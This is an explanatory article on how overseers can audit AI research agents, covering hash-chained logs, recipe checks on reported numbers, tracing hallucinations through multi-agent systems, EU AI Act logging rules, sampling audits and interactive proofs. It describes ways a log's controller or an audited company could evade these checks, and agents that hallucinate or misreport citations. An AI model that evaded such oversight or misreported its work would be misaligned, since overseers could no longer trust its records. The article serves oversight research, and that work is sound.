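A company could still delete an embarrassing entry from a log it keeps. To make this visible, the software includes the hash of each entry in the next one:

```
h1 = Hash(start value, entry 1)
h2 = Hash(h1, entry 2)
h3 = Hash(h2, entry 3)
...
h6 = Hash(h5, entry 6)
```

If the company deletes entry 3 (the query about benefits), the stored h4 no longer matches the entries before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a short program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers the entries, so its checker can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

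Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by deleting the entry and recomputing every later hash. They can also delete entries from the end, because the first five entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore recommends that somebody outside the company hold the latest hash and the number of entries. An overseer who already had h6 and the number 6 would notice either change. In the current release of BioFirewall's software, the same administrator controls both the log and the checker, so the chain detects accidental changes and tampering by outsiders, but not tampering by the administrator.

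The outside party has to receive the hash promptly, because a company that sends it only once a day can rewrite that day's entries first. *VCT* (2026) describes a scheme by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey that also changes the log's secret key as the log grows, so an intruder who takes over the machine cannot alter earlier entries without detection.

None of these methods can detect an unrecorded event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for this kind of log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

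### Recalculating a report's numbers

An overseer with the log and the stored documents can repeat the steps that don't involve a model. They can run the same query on index v12, look up quoted passages in the stored copies and recalculate the numbers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes research agents that must supply a program to regenerate every reported number, table and figure without any AI calls. Rerunning the whole agent is a poor test because, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, the model may make different choices the second time. If a rerun opened U1, that would not prove the original log false.

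Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, built a check of this kind for papers that AI agents write from experimental data. The software hashes all the data files before the writing begins. For each number it writes, the agent also writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the data. The software reruns the recipe after each edit, and the number passes if it meets three conditions:

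- The recipe's value rounds to the printed number.
- The recipe reads at least one raw data file, and no file it reads has changed since the start.
- The recipe neither contains the printed number nor does any rounding itself.

If the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8 percent and the recipe returns 81.8421, the agent receives a message with the correct value.

To test PaperAnchor, Nguyen and Bagci randomly sampled 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two models audited them separately and agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were right. PaperAnchor caught 12 of the 13 but also flagged 24 of the 193 correct numbers. A simpler check, which looked for a matching value among the stored results, caught only one error and flagged 22 correct numbers. It flagged correct numbers because agents often calculate new results that no file contains, and it missed errors because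 a large dataset usually has some value close to a wrong number.

It also mattered whether the check ran automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them. An average of 3.08 errors per paper remained with no check, 2.96 when the agent could choose whether to run it, and none when it ran automatically after each edit. The agent corrected errors that flattered the paper's results even when told to keep those results favourable. The planted errors were the easiest kind to catch, though, because each had a correct recipe.

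A recipe can also calculate the wrong thing. One agent reported 14 data series when there were only 12 distinct ones, and its recipe counted 14 too. The check doesn't test whether the data is true, either. It would pass both the dose of 820 milligrams and the drug review's average of +0.5. But the software records which files each recipe opens, so an overseer could see that the average used only three of the ten studies.

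### Which agent made the mistake

Research agents often work in teams, and an error can pass through several agents before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses logs to trace such errors in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searcher agents fetch and condense web pages, researcher agents write notes on the results, and an orchestrator produces the final report.

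For each sentence that needed a citation, a judge model looked for support in the material the agent had received. If it didn't find full support, it counted the sentence as a hallucination. If it found full support, it checked whether the agent had relied on uncited material, dropped the citation or cited only some of the necessary sources. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with at least one of these errors. For extracts, missing context that changed the meaning also counted as an error.

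| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planning | 22.0% | No separate planner | Not tested |
| Drafting chapters | No separate agent | 61.6% | No separate agent |
| Orchestrating | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summaries were much more accurate in the two systems that condensed one page at a time than in AI-Q, whose search tool summarised all the results of a query together.

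Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the final reports back to their source. If the orchestrator had faithfully repeated its input, they checked the agent that supplied it, and so on back to the original web page. AI-Q's researcher agents had a far higher error rate than its orchestrator, but much of what they wrote never reached the report, so the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports. The orchestrator introduced 52.6 percent of the errors in MS-Agent's reports and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, compared with 11 percent for MS-Agent and 95 percent for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model.

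In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users. None of the pages the tool had retrieved contained that claim. A researcher agent repeated it with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report. The orchestrator had summarised its input correctly, so its reasoning would not have revealed the error.

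The judge's labels matched people's on only 76 percent of 50 sentences, so the rates are approximate. The method also doesn't check whether the cited web pages are accurate, so a report that faithfully cited a false page would pass. Still, the results helped Hirsch and colleagues improve AI-Q. When they gave its orchestrator the original passages instead of the researchers' notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent.

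### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*), and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Companies that provide or use the systems must keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26, reprinted in a guide by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, 2025).

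None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Other parts of the Act already apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the bans on certain uses, the duties of general-purpose model developers and the requirement that new chatbots disclose that they are AI.

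The Act defines input data as data "on the basis of which the system produces an output" (SpringLex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*). That covers the three studies the drug review opened but arguably not the seven it left unopened. Article 12 also leaves most of the log's contents open, listing specifics only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passing faces with a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

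An overseer could use such a log to investigate a false match by comparing the camera image with the watchlist photo. The log would be much less useful for finding missed matches, because the minimum doesn't include images that led to no match. Storing those would mean keeping a picture of everyone who walked past.

AESIA's non-binding guide goes further and suggests recording the identity, source and type of all input data. For an insulin system, it suggests logging blood glucose before and after each dose, which could help a doctor spot a faulty sensor. The technical standards are still unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international logging standard had reached its final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists May 30, 2027, as the European standard's planned publication date, only six months before the first duties apply.

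### Privacy, storage, copyright and length

A hospital's retrieval log would contain patients' names in its queries and copies of their charts. The design in *aiAuthZ* encrypts this content and erases it after a set period. An overseer can still verify the chain, because it covers hashes of the content and not the encrypted text. The overseer can confirm that an entry existed but can no longer read it. For short content such as a child's weight, the hospital must also erase the random string it added to the content before hashing, or somebody could still guess the weight and check it against the hash.

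Text takes little space to store. A page of 2,500 words is about 16 kilobytes, so an agent that opened 200 such pages would add 3.2 megabytes to the log. Logs for a million such reports would need 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. They would need less if the system stored each page only once. Scans and video would need far more space.

Copyright may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A stored page is a copy of somebody's work, and whether a company may keep it depends on the licence and national law. Storing only a hash avoids the problem, but the hash is useless once the page is gone. Hirsch and colleagues relied on logged copies because a page may change or sit behind a paywall. Publishers of paywalled pages are probably the most likely to object to copies. One compromise is to store the passages the model used and a hash of the whole page.

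Long logs are less of a problem if software can search them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests judging a log by whether software can answer common audit questions from it, such as which source table a number came from. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives open-ended searches to other AI agents, which turn a run into a timeline. In one configuration, these agents have read-only access to the records and write their findings in a separate folder. Such agents can also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues' auditor missed about a fifth of the flawed projects even with the logs and code.

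Compiling a list of studies that the system saw but didn't open doesn't require AI. For the drug review, the list has five entries, which a person could read in an afternoon. An agent that searched the web for hours might leave thousands of pages unopened, and the overseer would have time to read only some of them.

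## Sampling audits: checking some inputs to judge the rest

An overseer who has time to read only some of the pages can still draw a conclusion about all of them, as long as they follow a stated rule for choosing which ones to read. Accountants use this method to check invoices, and organisers of drug trials use it to check patient data. A short calculation shows when a sample is large enough and when a large enough sample would take more time than the overseer has.

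### How many items to check

Suppose that a share p of a hospital's weight records are wrong, and an overseer draws n records at random and compares each with the nurse's note. One draw misses the wrong records with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives

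n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of records that are wrong | Checks needed to find one with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate p, so errors that are ten times rarer take about ten times as many checks. The size of the database hardly matters unless it is small. Whether the hospital has 100,000 records or ten million, 299 checks are enough for an error rate of 1 percent. If it has only 500 records and five are wrong, 225 checks are enough, because each check covers a noticeable share of the database.

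A clean sample doesn't show that there are no errors in the rest of the data. If 299 checks find no errors, the overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the records are wrong. In a database of a million records, almost 10,000 could still be wrong.

The formula is accurate only if the overseer recognises every wrong record they check. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles about checks of trial data against medical records and found no absolute measure of how accurate such checks are. If the overseer recognises only 80 percent of wrong records, p in the formula becomes 0.8 × p, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373.

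It also assumes the overseer draws each record separately. Suppose a hospital has 100 wards with 100 records each, and a badly adjusted scale has spoiled every record on one ward. Checking 299 records from across the hospital finds the problem about 95 percent of the time. Checking all 300 records on three randomly chosen wards takes about as much work but finds it only 3 percent of the time.

### Five bad documents in a million

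Random sampling is bad at catching rare errors, and planted documents are usually rare. If five documents in a pool of a million are bad, a random audit of 10,000 finds at least one of them only about 5 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, the overseer would have to read about 451,000 documents, nearly half the pool.

Five documents can still do a lot of damage, since one misled more than half of the research reports in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

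The overseer can do much better by checking the documents the system used for a particular answer. If the retrieval log shows that it used ten, checking those ten will find any bad document among them, as long as the checker can recognise it. This takes a thousandth of the work of the random audit, but it covers only one answer. It gives no information about the other 999,990 documents, any of which the system may retrieve for the next question.

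Checking only the documents the system used would also have found no problem with the drug review, since all three studies it opened were accurate. To detect the omission, the overseer has to sample from the seven studies the system left unopened. Six of the seven are unfavourable, so a single random draw would find an unfavourable study 86 percent of the time.

### Random, risk-weighted and use-weighted samples

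| Design | Which items the overseer is likelier to pick | Good for | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None, since all have the same chance | Estimating the error rate of a whole collection | Rare errors |
| Risk-weighted | Those that seem likelier to be wrong | Finding common kinds of error cheaply | Errors that nobody expects |
| Use-weighted | Those that the system relied on | Checking a particular answer | Documents that the system should have opened but didn't |

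Suppose a hospital has 10,000 recorded weights. Clerks typed 1,000 of them and got 2 percent wrong, while connected scales sent the other 9,000 and got 0.1 percent wrong. An overseer who checks 300 records at random has a 58 percent chance of finding an error. If all 300 checks are on typed records, the chance is above 99 percent. But an overseer who checks only typed records won't notice if a connected scale drifts, so it makes sense to keep some checks random.

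Risk-weighted results also need correcting before the overseer can use them to estimate errors in the whole database. If the overseer checks one typed record in four and one automatic record in a hundred, each typed error found stands for about four and each automatic error for about a hundred. Five typed errors and one automatic error would then give an estimate of about 120 errors in total.

### What clinical trials learned from checking data against its source

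People who run clinical trials have more experience with this problem than AI developers do. Staff at each hospital copy data from patients' medical records into the trial's forms. In source data verification, a monitor visits the hospital, or connects remotely, and compares the forms with the records. In many trials, monitors have checked every field. Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that this accounts for 25 to 40 percent of a trial's cost.

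The I-SPY COVID trial tested 11 treatments on 1,111 patients without checking its data against their medical records, because the pandemic ruled out visits by monitors. After the treatment arms had closed, a US government funder asked for the checks. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that monitors checked 340,532 fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36 percent. The monitors also found two new adverse events, and nine patients' recovery dates moved by one to seven days. None of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each field changed.

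The 0.36 percent may be too low for the trial as a whole, since hospitals and monitors chose the patients without formal guidance. A hospital that chooses which records to show probably won't show its messiest ones first. The detection formula doesn't apply to a sample chosen this way, however large it is.

In an older British cancer trial with 533 patients, monitors checked the important data for every patient, so selection was not a problem. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, compared the results before and after these checks. The monitors corrected 13 dates of death, two of them by exactly a year, and found 29 unrecorded deaths. The estimated effect on survival was the same to two decimal places.

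The result for tumour shrinkage did change. The odds that a patient's tumour shrank were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment as with the standard one before the check, and 1.67 times as high afterwards. Most of the difference came from CT scans that were in only one of the two datasets. The full check itself missed 35 scans and four ineligible patients that the original data had included.

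The survival results were still reliable because the errors were spread evenly across both groups of patients and largely cancelled out. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (2020) makes the general point that random errors hardly bias the results of large randomised trials. Errors don't cancel out in this way when an AI system calculates doses, because each dose depends on one child's record. If the system read five fields per dose and 0.36 percent of fields were wrong, about 18 doses in a thousand would rely on at least one wrong field. Many of those errors would be harmless, but recording 28 as 82 could give a child the wrong dose.

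### Partial checks and the trouble with guessing risk

If full checks find so little, partial ones may be enough. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) tested this by randomly assigning 213 hospital sites in 11 trials to extensive or reduced monitoring. In the reduced version, monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented. They checked other key data for at least 20 percent of patients, or 50 percent at sites with noticeable problems. In medium-risk trials, they also checked every field for one randomly chosen patient per site.

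Independent auditors, who did not know how each site had been monitored, then looked for serious violations of the trial's rules. They found about as many in both groups, although reduced monitoring used less than half the resources. This supports sampling, but neither version worked especially well, since the auditors found at least one serious violation for 996 of the 1,618 patients they examined. The study also left out high-risk trials, and Hamidi and colleagues still describe the evidence that reduced checks match full ones as only moderate.

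Newer trials use similar rules. The protocol of *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain* (2026) requires monitors to check all data on consent, eligibility, main outcomes and harms, but only 20 percent of the rest. In *Non-invasive vessel fractional flow reserve versus fractional flow reserve guidance* (2026), monitors will randomly sample at least 5 percent of the data if its quality looks poor.

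Such rules depend on somebody guessing correctly where the problems are, and trial organisers have not been very good at it. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, studied three cancer trials that used warning signs, such as late forms and missing answers, to decide which sites to visit. They paired each of 42 flagged sites with a similar site that had fewer warning signs, and monitors visited both. The monitors found new serious problems at 88.1 percent of the flagged sites and 81.0 percent of the others. The signs were still of some use, since the gap widened to 85.7 versus 59.5 percent when the researchers left out failures to renew patients' consent.

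*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (2017) found fewer problems in a Swiss hospital's studies classed as high-risk than in its other studies, probably because organisers had planned the high-risk ones more carefully. An overseer of an AI system has less history to go on than the hospital did, so a risk score for documents would need testing against a random sample before anyone relied on it.

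### Checking against the original or against a copy

The errors an audit can find depend on what the checker compares the data with. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (2008) collected published audits of medical databases. Audits that compared the database with the trial's own forms found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields, while those that went back to the original source found 976. The second group covered different databases, mostly patient registries, so access to the source does not explain the whole gap. But a comparison with the form can only find errors made after the form was filled in. If a clerk had miscopied the child's weight onto the form as 82 and then typed 82 into the database, the audit would have recorded a match.

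Reviewers can find some errors by reading the data alone, such as a weight of 82 kilograms recorded for a seven-year-old. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring* (2024) describes a trial in which about 60 percent of the errors in critical data were of this kind. Finding the other 40 percent, which affected 2.1 percent of the critical data, required checking the source.

Fraud can reverse the advantage, because someone who invents a patient can also invent the medical record. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe a stroke trial in which one site fabricated data on 438 patients. Monitors visiting the site missed the fraud, but statistical checks on the combined data caught it. Fabricated numbers often have patterns that no single record reveals, like the copied rows Carlisle found in spreadsheets.

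### Interactive proofs

In all these trials, the overseer's side did the checking. The overseer would have less work if the company under review did most of the checking and the overseer only had to make sure that the company hadn't lied. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since 1985, when László Babai and, separately, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

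A colour-blind person can use a sampling audit to check a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend is right every time. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After enough correct answers, the colour-blind person is convinced that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

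An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover will usually convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that any prover, however clever, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary thresholds, under which the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least two-thirds and a false claim from any prover with probability at most one-third. The verifier can make both kinds of error much less likely by repeating the protocol.

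Researchers have since extended the idea to data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) considers a verifier who has a few random examples and wants to check what an untrusted party learned from many more. For rules that depend on only a few features of each example, the verifier needs the same number of examples no matter how many other features there are.

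### A spot check of 400 citations

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies interactive proofs to claims about AI models, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. The method works for the share of records that pass any yes-or-no test, so an overseer could also use it to check claims about citations.

Suppose that a company says 80 percent of its research agent's citations support the sentences they are attached to, when the true figure is 70 percent. Checking a citation means opening the source and reading it, which is slow. The simplest protocol in the paper would go like this:

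1. The overseer draws 400 citations at random from real reports and sends the list to the company.
2. The company checks all 400 and reports a 1 for each citation that supports its sentence and a 0 for each that doesn't.
3. The overseer averages the 400 values and rejects the claim if the average is too far from 80 percent.
4. The overseer picks some of the 400 at random, checks them independently and rejects the claim if any reported value is false.

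About 280 of the 400 citations support their sentences. If the company reports them honestly, the average is 70 percent, which contradicts its claim. To reach 80 percent, it has to report 320 by changing at least 40 zeros to ones. Each false value moves the average by only 1/400, so a large overstatement requires many false values, and the overseer can find one by checking a few citations at random.

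The number of checks depends on the gap g, which is the difference between the largest error the overseer will accept in a claim and the smallest error that must lead to rejection. The company has to report on the order of 1/g² values, and the overseer has to recheck on the order of 1/g. With g = 0.05, 1/g² is 400. If the reported average is 5 points too high for the sample, at least 5 percent of the values are false, and the chance that 59 random checks include one of them is

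1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951.

The overseer therefore reads 59 sources and the company reads 400. If the gap were ten times smaller, the company would have to read 100 times as many sources, and the overseer only 10 times as many.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the 400 citations may differ by a few percentage points from the agent's citations in general. To get a strict guarantee that allows for this, using the sample size from Couteau and colleagues' proof and a 5 percent allowance for an unlucky sample, the company would have to report 11,805 values. If the claim was false, the overseer could count on at least 1.25 percent of those values being false. The overseer would need 239 checks, still only about 2 percent of the company's work, to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

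### When honest checkers disagree

The protocol above rejects a claim after one false value. That is harsh when the values are matters of judgment, such as whether a source supports a sentence, because two careful readers can disagree. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a second protocol that tolerates some disagreement, but it works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the two sides.

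If the company and the overseer disagree on 2 percent of citations, a gap of 0.05 shrinks to an effective gap of 0.05 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the company's work rises from 400 checks to 10,000 and the overseer's from 20 to 500. At 2.5 percent disagreement, the protocol stops working. The jury of models that Li and colleagues tested disagreed with a human expert far more often than that, so an overseer could not use it for the rechecks.

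### Fixing the values before the draw

The order of the steps matters as much as the number of checks. If the company knew which 400 citations the overseer would draw, it could correct those and leave the rest alone. If it knew which 59 the overseer would recheck, it could report those truthfully and lie about the other 341. So the reports must be final before the overseer draws the 400, and the 400 values must be final before the overseer picks the 59. The company can publish a hash commitment at each stage to prove that it changed nothing afterwards.

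The overseer could also cheat, or be accused of picking unrepresentative citations. For audits on generated test data, Couteau and colleagues suggest using a future public event, such as a lottery draw, to determine the sample. Before the draw, everyone agrees on the model, the test and the rule for turning the lottery numbers into a sample. A lottery is a good choice because anyone able to rig it would profit more from winning it than from passing an audit.

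A public sample also lets several auditors share the company's work. The company evaluates the sample once, and each auditor chooses a few values to recheck. Those choices must stay secret until the company has committed to its answers, so the auditors can't draw them from the lottery that picked the sample. The scheme assumes that the model stays the same throughout, so its guarantee doesn't cover a company that could quietly change its model after seeing the sample.

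### What the overseer still has to collect

The prover saves the overseer a lot of checking but much less data collection. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the data comes from the real world, the verifier needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, no matter how long it questions the prover. A dishonest company can behave exactly as an honest one with a better agent would, so only the citations that the overseer draws can expose it, and it takes hundreds of them to tell 75 percent from 80 percent. Claims close to 0 or 100 percent can take fewer samples to check. If the company said that every citation was sound, 59 random citations would be enough to catch an error rate of 5 percent, by the detection formula.

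A generator of artificial test questions avoids this limit, because both sides can produce the same questions from a short random code. The overseer then needs to generate and check only about 1/g of them. But the resulting certificate covers only the agent's performance on artificial questions, and the agent's citations may be worse on customers' questions.

Some claims need even more data. Suppose a company says that its audit tool draws evenly from a pool of k documents. Canonne and colleagues explain that verifying this takes on the order of √k samples, even with a prover's help. For a million documents, √k is 1,000. If the tool secretly ignored half the pool, each document would still look normal, and the only clue would be that documents repeated more often than expected. In 5,000 draws, an even tool would produce about 12 repeated pairs and the faulty one about 25, but in 100 draws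 neither would be likely to produce any. The prover can't help because an honest prover would only describe an even draw, and the overseer already knows what that looks like.

It is easier to prove that a draw is far from even. Canonne and colleagues show that the number of samples a prover needs to convince a verifier of this does not grow with the size of the pool. In one method, similar to the test with the balls, the overseer secretly takes a document either from the tool or at random from the full list, and the prover has to say which. A prover who knows which documents the tool favours will usually be right, but no prover can do much better than chance if the tool is nearly even. A critic with inside knowledge could therefore expose a badly skewed sample far more easily than the company could prove that a sample was fair.

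For other questions, a prover greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but some are still required. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, give the example of estimating how many different items a source contains. With N possible items, this takes nearly N samples without a prover and about √N with one. They also point out that an overseer's questions to the prover can reveal what is in its sample, which is a risk when the data is confidential. Their protocols limit this leak by adding randomness, which sometimes requires more samples.

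All of these results depend on the overseer's samples coming from the real source. If the company supplied the 400 citations, it could choose good ones. If it supplied the 59 documents for the recheck, it could edit them to match the agent's sentences, and every check would pass. The overseer in the British cancer trial had a better option in the national death register, which neither the hospitals nor the trial's organisers maintained, and which gave the same estimate of survival as the visits to 75 hospitals.

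## Measuring whether the evidence was cherry-picked

A spot check of citations covers only the documents the agent opened, so it can't reveal a one-sided choice of documents. If the system in the drug review had opened three unfavourable studies, it would have reported −0.5 instead of +0.5, with equally accurate citations.

The initial ranking of documents can change how a search proceeds. Xiao and colleagues ran 108 pairs of searches with a public research agent. Both searches in a pair began with the same query and document pool, but one ranked supporting documents first and the other ranked opposing documents first. By the fourth round, the agent had written different queries in 64 percent of the pairs and chosen a different series of documents in 75 percent.

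### Correcting the average of the documents read

Xiao and colleagues' method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction, estimates the average score of the whole candidate pool from the few documents that the agent opened. It uses a log of how likely the agent was to choose each document and gives less weight to the likelier ones. Similarly, a pollster whose calls reach retired people twice as easily as working people can count each retired person's answer half as much.

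Suppose the log of the drug review shows that, at each pick, every favourable study had a 0.2 chance of being chosen and every unfavourable study had a chance of 1/30. The four favourable studies then had a combined chance of 0.8, although they make up only 40 percent of the pool. The correction divides each score by the study's chance times the number of studies in the pool:

favourable: 0.5 / (10 × 0.2) = +0.25

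unfavourable: −0.5 / (10 × 1/30) = −1.5

A rare unfavourable pick therefore counts six times as much as a common favourable one. Over many picks, the average is

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.1,

which is the true average of the pool. Without the correction, it would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = +0.3.

The correction is right on average, but an overseer usually has only one search to work from. In the drug review, the three favourable picks contribute +0.25 each, so the corrected estimate is also +0.25. That is closer to −0.1 than the +0.5 the system reported, but it has the wrong sign. If the chances stay the same at every pick, about half of all three-pick searches will give this result (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most of the others will have two favourable picks and one unfavourable one, which gives −0.33 and so overshoots.

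Predictions can reduce this problem. Before the search begins, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool from features such as its title. The log then only has to correct the errors in those predictions. The full formula is

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s),

where the sum covers the documents that the agent opened, and

- N is the number of documents in the pool, and K is the largest number of picks allowed;
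- Y is an opened document's actual score, and m is its predicted score;
- m̄ is the average predicted score across the whole pool;
- p is the chance that the agent would choose that document at that point;
- s is the chance that the search would get that far before stopping.

The calculation above is the simplest case, with every prediction at zero and a search that always makes three picks. A model might instead predict +0.3 for each favourable study and −0.3 for each unfavourable one, which gets the directions right but understates the strength. The average prediction is then −0.06, and each favourable pick gives a correction of (0.5 − 0.3) / (10 × 0.2) = 0.1. After three favourable picks, the average correction is still 0.1, so the estimate is −0.06 + 0.1 = +0.04. This is much closer to the truth than the +0.25 produced when every prediction is zero.

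Short searches still give erratic results, so Xiao and colleagues keep only part of the correction, about 55 percent in their main medical test. They also limit the estimate to between −1 and +1, because a few unlikely picks can push it outside that range.

### Documents that the search could not reach

The formula fails for a document with no chance of being chosen, because no search could ever reveal its score. The overseer can then only calculate a range, by assuming that all the unreachable documents score −1 and then that they all score +1. If 20 percent of the pool is unreachable and the rest averages 0.5, the pool average lies between

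0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The drug review's retrieval log shows that a language filter removed one unfavourable study and that another ranked too low to appear. If the system had no chance of opening either, only the other eight studies can be used for the estimate. They average zero, and the range runs from −0.2 to +0.2. That range contains the true value of −0.1, but the overseer can't tell whether the evidence is favourable or unfavourable overall.

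The range is least useful for a search that always opens the top result. Xiao and colleagues simulated searches with no randomness, in which the agent could reach only 3.6 percent of the documents on average. Their ranges contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but the range covers about 96 percent of the scale when the agent can reach so few documents.

The method therefore needs an agent that chooses partly at random and records the probability of each choice, which ordinary research agents don't do. For the test with the public agent, the researchers replaced its search tool with one that drew documents at random with known probabilities. If a company did the same, its agent would sometimes open a less promising document. The company might not need to record exact probabilities, since in a simulation the method was just as accurate with probabilities estimated from the visible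 rankings.

### How much the correction helped

The medical test used 200 review questions with 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two language models searched for four rounds on each question. The other tests used 36 contested claims, each with documents for and against it. The table gives the average distance between each estimate and the true pool average, on the scale from −1 to +1.

| Estimate | Medical reviews, four rounds | Public agent, first two picks | Contested claims, up to ten rounds |
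|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.573 | 0.411 |
| Predictions for the whole pool alone | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.420 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.158 | 0.229 | 0.310 |

On the medical reviews, the correction reduced the error by 9.2 percent, but only because the researchers scaled it down. At full strength, the error was 0.189, higher than with no correction.

The reduction with the public agent was 60.1 percent, but predicting the contents of the unopened documents achieved 58 percent on its own. The record of how the search selected documents therefore added very little. The corrected estimate still put 31 percent of the searches in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative).

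In the ten-round test, simpler methods did better. One gave every question the same answer, the average from a separate set of questions, and had an error of 0.279. Another took the average of the documents that were read and moved it three-quarters of the way towards that fixed answer, which gave an error of 0.243.

Moving any estimate towards a fixed number makes it more stable, so Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with simple shrinkage of this kind. At equal accuracy, their method depended less on document order in 10 of 28 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other 18. At equal stability, it was more accurate in 3 comparisons and less accurate in 10.

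These results only modestly support the weighting by probability. An overseer might start with the easier step of having a model predict the direction of every document in the pool, which needs no log of probabilities. If the predictions lean the opposite way from the agent's report, the unopened documents are worth reading.

### Why a corrected estimate doesn't measure the search's effect

An overseer can't use the correction to measure how much the search distorted the evidence. With the selection chances above, the system's own picks average +0.3 and random picks would average −0.1, so the system's way of choosing shifted the average by 0.4. After correction, both searches give −0.1 on average, so the difference between them is zero even though the model read very different evidence.

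Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds for any method that recovers the same pool average regardless of the search. To measure the effect of a search, somebody has to change it and run it again. The researchers did this in 4,800 runs, comparing the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, and its decision to stop with a fixed length of ten rounds.

A further test measured how repeatable the effects on each question were, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. The effect of which documents the agent chose scored about 0.68, and the effect of when it stopped scored only about 0.10. After a few repeated runs, an overseer could reasonably tell a company that its agent chose one-sided documents on a particular question, but would have little evidence about whether it stopped too soon.

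### Who decides the pool

The measured bias depends on which documents are in the pool. If the company leaves out the six unfavourable drug studies, the pool average becomes +0.5 and the measured bias disappears. A critic could add ten weak unfavourable studies and lower the average to −0.3.

The scoring also involves choices. In the medical test, a score records how likely a study is to have found a significant increase or decrease in an outcome. It doesn't record the size of the change or whether patients benefited, and a small trial counts as much as a large one. Xiao and colleagues allow other weights, such as ones for quality or duplicate sources, as long as somebody sets them in advance.

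A public register of drug trials would again help, because neither side compiled it. When the two sides can't agree on a pool, the overseer can calculate the average for each side's version. If the report's conclusion is far from both averages, the disagreement doesn't matter much.

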